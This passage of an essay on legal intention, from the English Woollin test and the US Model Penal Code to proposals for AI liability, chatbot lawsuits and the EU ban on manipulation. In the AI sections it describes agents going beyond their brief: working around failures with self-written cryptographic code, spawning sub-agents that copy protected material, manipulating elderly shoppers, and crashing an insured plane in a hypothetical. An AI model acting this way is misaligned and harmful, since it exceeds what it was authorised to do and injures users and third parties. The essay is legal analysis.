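The Lords narrowed the test in *Moloney* (1985), where a man had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster. The foreseen probability now had to be "little short of overwhelming". But the Lords also suggested that juries ask whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. This was confusing because a natural consequence can be unlikely, such as pregnancy after a single act of sex. A year later, two striking miners appealed against murder convictions.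 They had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague from getting to work, and it killed his taxi driver. The Lords agreed that the suggested questions were misleading because they left out probability. In *Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal supplied the phrase "virtual certainty".

Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under the direction they approved, jurors may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure of two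 things:

1. Death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's action, barring some unforeseen intervention.
2. The defendant appreciated that this was so.

The plane bomber meets both conditions, so a jury may find that he intended to kill. It is less clear whether the jury must do so. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes this kind of foresight a form of intention. But the direction states only when a jury may *not* find intention. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated such foresight as evidence of intention rather than intention itself, though it thought there was little difference between the two readings.

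In the plane bomber's case, it matters whether foresight is only evidence of intent or is enough by itself for murder. He bombed the plane for the insurance money, knowing that he would kill people. Foresight can be evidence of a defendant's aim when that aim is unknown. But this man's aim is known, so his foresight is no evidence that he was also aiming at the deaths. If he is guilty of murder, it must be because knowing that he would kill is enough by itself.

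The words "virtually certain" are also a problem if the man thinks the bomb has only an even chance of going off. The deaths are then far from certain, although he is trying to cause an explosion that he knows would kill everyone. In 1993 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, proposed a definition that covers him. Under it, a person would also intentionally cause any result that he knew would occur in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded* in his purpose of causing some other result. Duff favours a similar rule.

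That change would not cover a terrorist who plants a bomb, gives a warning in time to clear the area, and kills an expert who is trying to defuse it, because the bomb could explode as planned without killing anyone. Lord Steyn accepted that such a terrorist might not be guilty of murder, but pointed out that a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

### Purpose and knowledge in the United States

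American lawyers can avoid some of these difficulties by using two words. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many states have drawn on, distinguishes them as follows:

- A person causes a result *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause it.
- He causes it *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.

The Code defines "intentionally" as purposely, so under it the bomber kills the passengers knowingly but not intentionally. He is still guilty of murder, because the Code's definition of murder includes killing people knowingly. An English and an American court could both convict him on the same facts but disagree about whether he intended to kill.

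In law, a person can cause harm knowingly even if she would prefer not to cause it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo No 8 Changes for Second Draft Report No 2* (2017) gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She kills the night guard knowingly because she is practically certain that he will die, even though she would prefer not to hurt him.

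If the bomb fails, the crime is an attempt, which normally requires a criminal purpose. But *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from a criminal law textbook, explains that the Code makes an exception for someone who believes that the result will occur. In its example, a woman plants a bomb on a plane to kill her husband, and the bomb doesn't go off. She is guilty of attempting to murder him because his death was her purpose. Under the exception, she is also guilty of attempting to murder the other passengers if she believed that they would die too. The same exception makes the insurance bomber guilty of attempting to murder everyone on board.

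*Recklessness*, the level below knowledge, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Negligence* requires only that the person should have been aware of such a risk. Most harm from AI systems is likely to fall into these two categories, because developers are rarely practically certain that a system will injure a given person.

### Substantial certainty in civil cases

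A victim who sues for compensation may also have to prove intent. American courts often rely on the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs. According to the passage that CALI reproduces, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it, or knowing that it is "substantially certain to result". This definition covers both of the Code's categories, so under it the plane bomber intends the deaths.

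The table applies each standard to him.

| Standard | What it requires | Do the passengers' deaths meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's direct intention | The prospect of the result helped lead him to act | No |
| Bentham's oblique intention | He had the result in mind and it seemed likely | Yes |
| *Woollin* | The result was virtually certain and he appreciated this | Yes, so a jury may find intent |
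| Model Penal Code: purposely | The result was his conscious object | No |
| Model Penal Code: knowingly | He was aware that the result was practically certain | Yes |
| Restatement of Torts | He had the purpose of producing the result, or knew it was substantially certain | Yes, by the second route |

A civil court can find someone liable for an intentional wrong even if he neither wanted nor expected the injury. CALI's textbook describes a Louisiana case in which a worker called Derouen, as a prank, sprayed gas from a cutting torch between the legs of a colleague who was welding. The gas caught fire and burned the colleague badly. The jury decided that Derouen had not committed an intentional wrong, apparently because he had not meant to hurt anyone. An appeal court reversed the verdict and ordered him and his insurer to pay about $174,000. It held that battery requires only an intention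 to make harmful or offensive contact, and that Derouen must at least have known that the gas would touch his colleague.

Read literally, the substantial-certainty standard would also make many ordinary businesses intentional wrongdoers. Helmreich and Pritchard use the term "aggregative agents" for large organisations, such as airlines and hospitals, that can hardly operate without occasionally injuring or killing someone. They don't conclude that these organisations are negligent, let alone intentional wrongdoers. The Restatement's official comments suggest limiting the standard to cases where the defendant knows he will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group within a limited area.

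The passengers on a plane are such a group, but a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users are not. Even when the company's system flags a user as being in crisis, the company would still have to know that its chatbot was substantially certain to harm that particular user, which it seldom will. Under the suggested limit, a company can therefore be sure that it will harm somebody without legally intending to harm anyone.

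### Williams and Duff

The English legal scholar Glanville Williams thought that the law should count oblique intention as intention. In his view, a person's knowledge that a death is virtually certain is itself an intention to kill in law, not merely evidence of one. He wanted the legal meaning of "intention" to stay close to the ordinary one, but thought there were sound reasons for the two to differ. The example of the plane bomber seems to have originated with him. Lord Hailsham took it from a Law Commission report, and Williams later pointed out that the Commission had taken it from one of his books.

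Duff prefers to separate what a person *intends* from what he does *intentionally*. He agrees that someone who plants a bomb knowing it will kill is a murderer, but he thinks this is because the killing is intentional. In his view, legislators should decide for each offence whether intentional action is enough or whether the offender must have aimed at the result.

Williams objected that the distinction between an intentional killing and an intended one was too subtle for a courtroom, because no judge or juror would see it. Knobe's surveys about the chairman suggest that Williams was wrong about jurors, but they also provide a better argument for his objection. If people respond so differently to "intentionally" and "intention", a verdict could depend on which word the judge uses.

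The plane bomber case does little to settle the dispute, because it raises the closeness problem again. Duff suspects that the bomber intends to kill the passengers, because destroying a plane includes destroying what is in it. He makes the same point about a pilot who bombs a whole town to destroy one factory, but not about a pilot who aims at the factory. Duff admits he is uncertain, and he has reason to be, because under his own failure test the bomber does not intend the deaths. The bomber's plan would have succeeded even if every passenger had parachuted to safety.

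When the Second World War began, the defendant in *Steane* was trapped in Germany with his family, and he made radio broadcasts for the Germans after they threatened him. An English court later convicted him of acting "with intent to assist the enemy". The Court of Criminal Appeal overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family from a concentration camp.

Williams also thought that Steane should have gone free, but on the ground of duress. In his view, Steane did intend to assist the enemy. If Steane could deny that intention, so could someone who made the same broadcasts for money, since he was only after his fee. Duff replies that Steane would have made the broadcasts even if he had thought they would hinder the German war effort, so he did not intend to benefit it. But Duff recognises that if "assisting" the enemy just means carrying out the enemy's instructions,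 Steane did intend to assist.

Williams seems to have the better explanation of why Steane should go free and the paid broadcaster should not. The two broadcasters may have had the same attitude to the German war effort, but only Steane's family was threatened.

Duff's approach is more helpful where a person's job limits what she has to answer for. A doctor prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen, knowing that this may make it easier for a man to commit the crime of having sex with her. A shopkeeper who knowingly supplied contraceptives for that purpose might be guilty of assisting the crime. The doctor can reply that her duty is to her patient's health. For Duff, whether she *intentionally* assists the crime depends partly on what she is responsible for, so the court has to discuss her responsibilities openly. If foresight of a near-certain result always counted as intention, she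 would need a special exception.

Williams and Duff therefore both need a moral judgement at some point, Williams in the defences and Duff in the idea of intentional action. The Model Penal Code avoids much of the argument about words by using "purposely" and "knowingly", which are much harder to confuse than "intended" and "intentional". Legislators can choose between the Code's two terms for each crime. Other English lawyers have wanted to go further than Duff. *Rationality in murder* replies to William Wilson, who had proposed abolishing oblique intent in murder.

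### Proposals for AI

All these standards refer to somebody's state of mind. When an AI system causes harm through steps that nobody chose or predicted, there may be no human with the required state of mind, and nobody can sue or prosecute the system because it is not a legal person.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), describes AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for people. According to Gervais and Nay, Ayres and Balkin say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold actors to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. A court using the second method would ask whether the people who built and used a system took enough care. This works well for most accidents but less well for wrongs defined partly by the wrongdoer's aim, such as fraud, because saying something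 false through carelessness is not fraud.

Gervais and Nay think it would be a mistake either to rule out AI intentions altogether or to make AI systems legal persons. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts often apply it without finding out what anyone was thinking. In one American contract case, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes but not others, for example in a civil claim but not a criminal charge. The people behind the system would be liable, much as an employer is liable for what employees do at work.

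They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it persists towards a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it works in a sensitive setting, such as healthcare or services for children

To support the second factor, they ran fifty trials in which an AI agent's attempts at a task kept failing. The agents never drifted from their objective, and some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code to get around the obstacles. This is the kind of persistence Bratman describes.

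However, only the first two factors are evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. A system is no more likely to be pursuing one because its users are children or because its workings are hard to understand. These are good reasons to make a company pay for harm or explain itself, but calling the conduct "intentional" for those reasons could mislead a jury about what the system was doing.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, separate aim from foresight. After a harm, a court would examine three features of the AI system: its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety architecture as a stand-in for reasonable care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, organisations and AI systems involved affected each other, and use it to divide the blame among the humans. In one of their examples, a user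 asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents.

Mukherjee and Chang compare their proposal to a Roman solution to a similar problem. Slaves could not be parties to a lawsuit, but they often ran businesses with a fund that their master had given them. If a slave made a deal on the master's orders, the master was liable for all of it. If the slave was only managing the fund, the master was liable up to the fund's value. The comparison shows how the law can match a person's liability to what he authorised without deciding what his agent is. But the Romans denied legal standing to people who plainly had minds, so we cannot judge from an agent's lack of legal standing whether it has intentions.

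*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that developers could run before any harm occurs. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and average the scores. An average below 1 would put the system at the lowest of five levels, and an average of 3.6 or more would put it at the highest. Systems at higher levels would need closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imagined assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, which would put it at the second-highest level. A lawyer might then have to approve the important clauses in its contracts. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test.

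The average can hide a lack of foresight, which matters most here. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2. That would put it at the same level as the contract assistant, though it might not foresee that it was about to hurt someone. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that developers could limit how far ahead a system plans to reduce its foresight. That would lower its score, but it could also make the system worse at noticing harm before causing it. The score also measures how much a system behaves like an intentional agent in general, so the terror bomber and the tactical bomber would get the same score.

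None of the four proposals requires an AI system to have a real mental state. Ayres and Balkin assume it has none, and the others rely on behaviour or design. To compare them, suppose a company tells an AI agent to recover as much money as it can from a failing cargo business, and the agent arranges for an insured plane to crash.

| Proposal | What a court or regulator would ask |
|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Did the people who built and used the agent take reasonable care? |
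| Gervais and Nay | Is there enough reason to treat the crash as intentional for this kind of claim, and who should answer for it? |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Was the agent pursuing the payout, did it predict the deaths, what safeguards did it have, and whose choices explain this? |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Had the agent scored high enough beforehand to need closer supervision? |

Mukherjee and Chang's questions are the closest to those a court would ask about the human bomber. The answers would still show only that the agent foresaw the deaths, not that it intended them, unless the court also adopted a rule like *Woollin*'s.

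### Developers and platforms in court

The best-known lawsuits against technology companies have mostly not addressed what a machine intends. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform and took his own life. His mother sued for wrongful death, negligence and defective design. According to Gervais and Nay, she argued that the defendants had released, without adequate safeguards, a system that posed a foreseeable and unreasonable risk to vulnerable users, and did not claim that the chatbot intended to harm her son.

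In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims, although the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The court let the case proceed on the basis that the app's design could be defective and that the company knew, or should have known, that users could become dependent on it. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided the case.

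If a developer programs a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot does so by exploiting their emotional vulnerability, Gervais and Nay call the resulting harm "the successful execution of the design goal". This may be true of dependence, but not of a user's death, which doesn't keep anyone using the product.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the issue of intent more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in a California court that August. Their original claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide, and their lawyers described the change as one from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. OpenAI denied responsibility in its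 response.

"Intentional misconduct" here could mean a deliberate act or an intended harm. If the allegation is true, OpenAI deliberately changed its safeguards, but that doesn't show that it intended anybody's death or even knew that any particular user would die. The claims about design and negligence require neither that intent nor that knowledge. Whether the change was deliberate matters mainly for how much OpenAI is to blame and whether it should pay *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

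A similar issue arose in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about social media. The plaintiff, a young woman, said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", a finding that California law requires for punitive damages.

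The companies could be found to have acted with malice, oppression or fraud without having tried to hurt her, since any one of the three is enough. California's civil code defines malice to include conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, but also "despicable conduct" that shows a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company can meet the second definition if it knows about a serious danger and carries on regardless. Oppression likewise requires conscious disregard, not an aim to injure. Fraud does require intent, but the intent is to deceive someone or hide a fact. The claim for compensation was based on negligence, and the finding that supported punishment could rest entirely on what the companies knew and ignored.

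### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has barred companies from selling or using AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

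The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company was trying to distort anyone's behaviour. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to increase sales, and the assistant learns to frighten elderly customers into buying insurance they can't afford. The company can't defend itself just by showing that it only wanted sales. The Act's introductory text adds that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm.

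Intention still has some role in the rule. The word "purposefully" describes the manipulative techniques, so a company might argue that nobody chose the ones its assistant learned. Under the introductory text, regulators also may not presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. But once the company has seen complaints from frightened customers, it can no longer call the effect unforeseeable.
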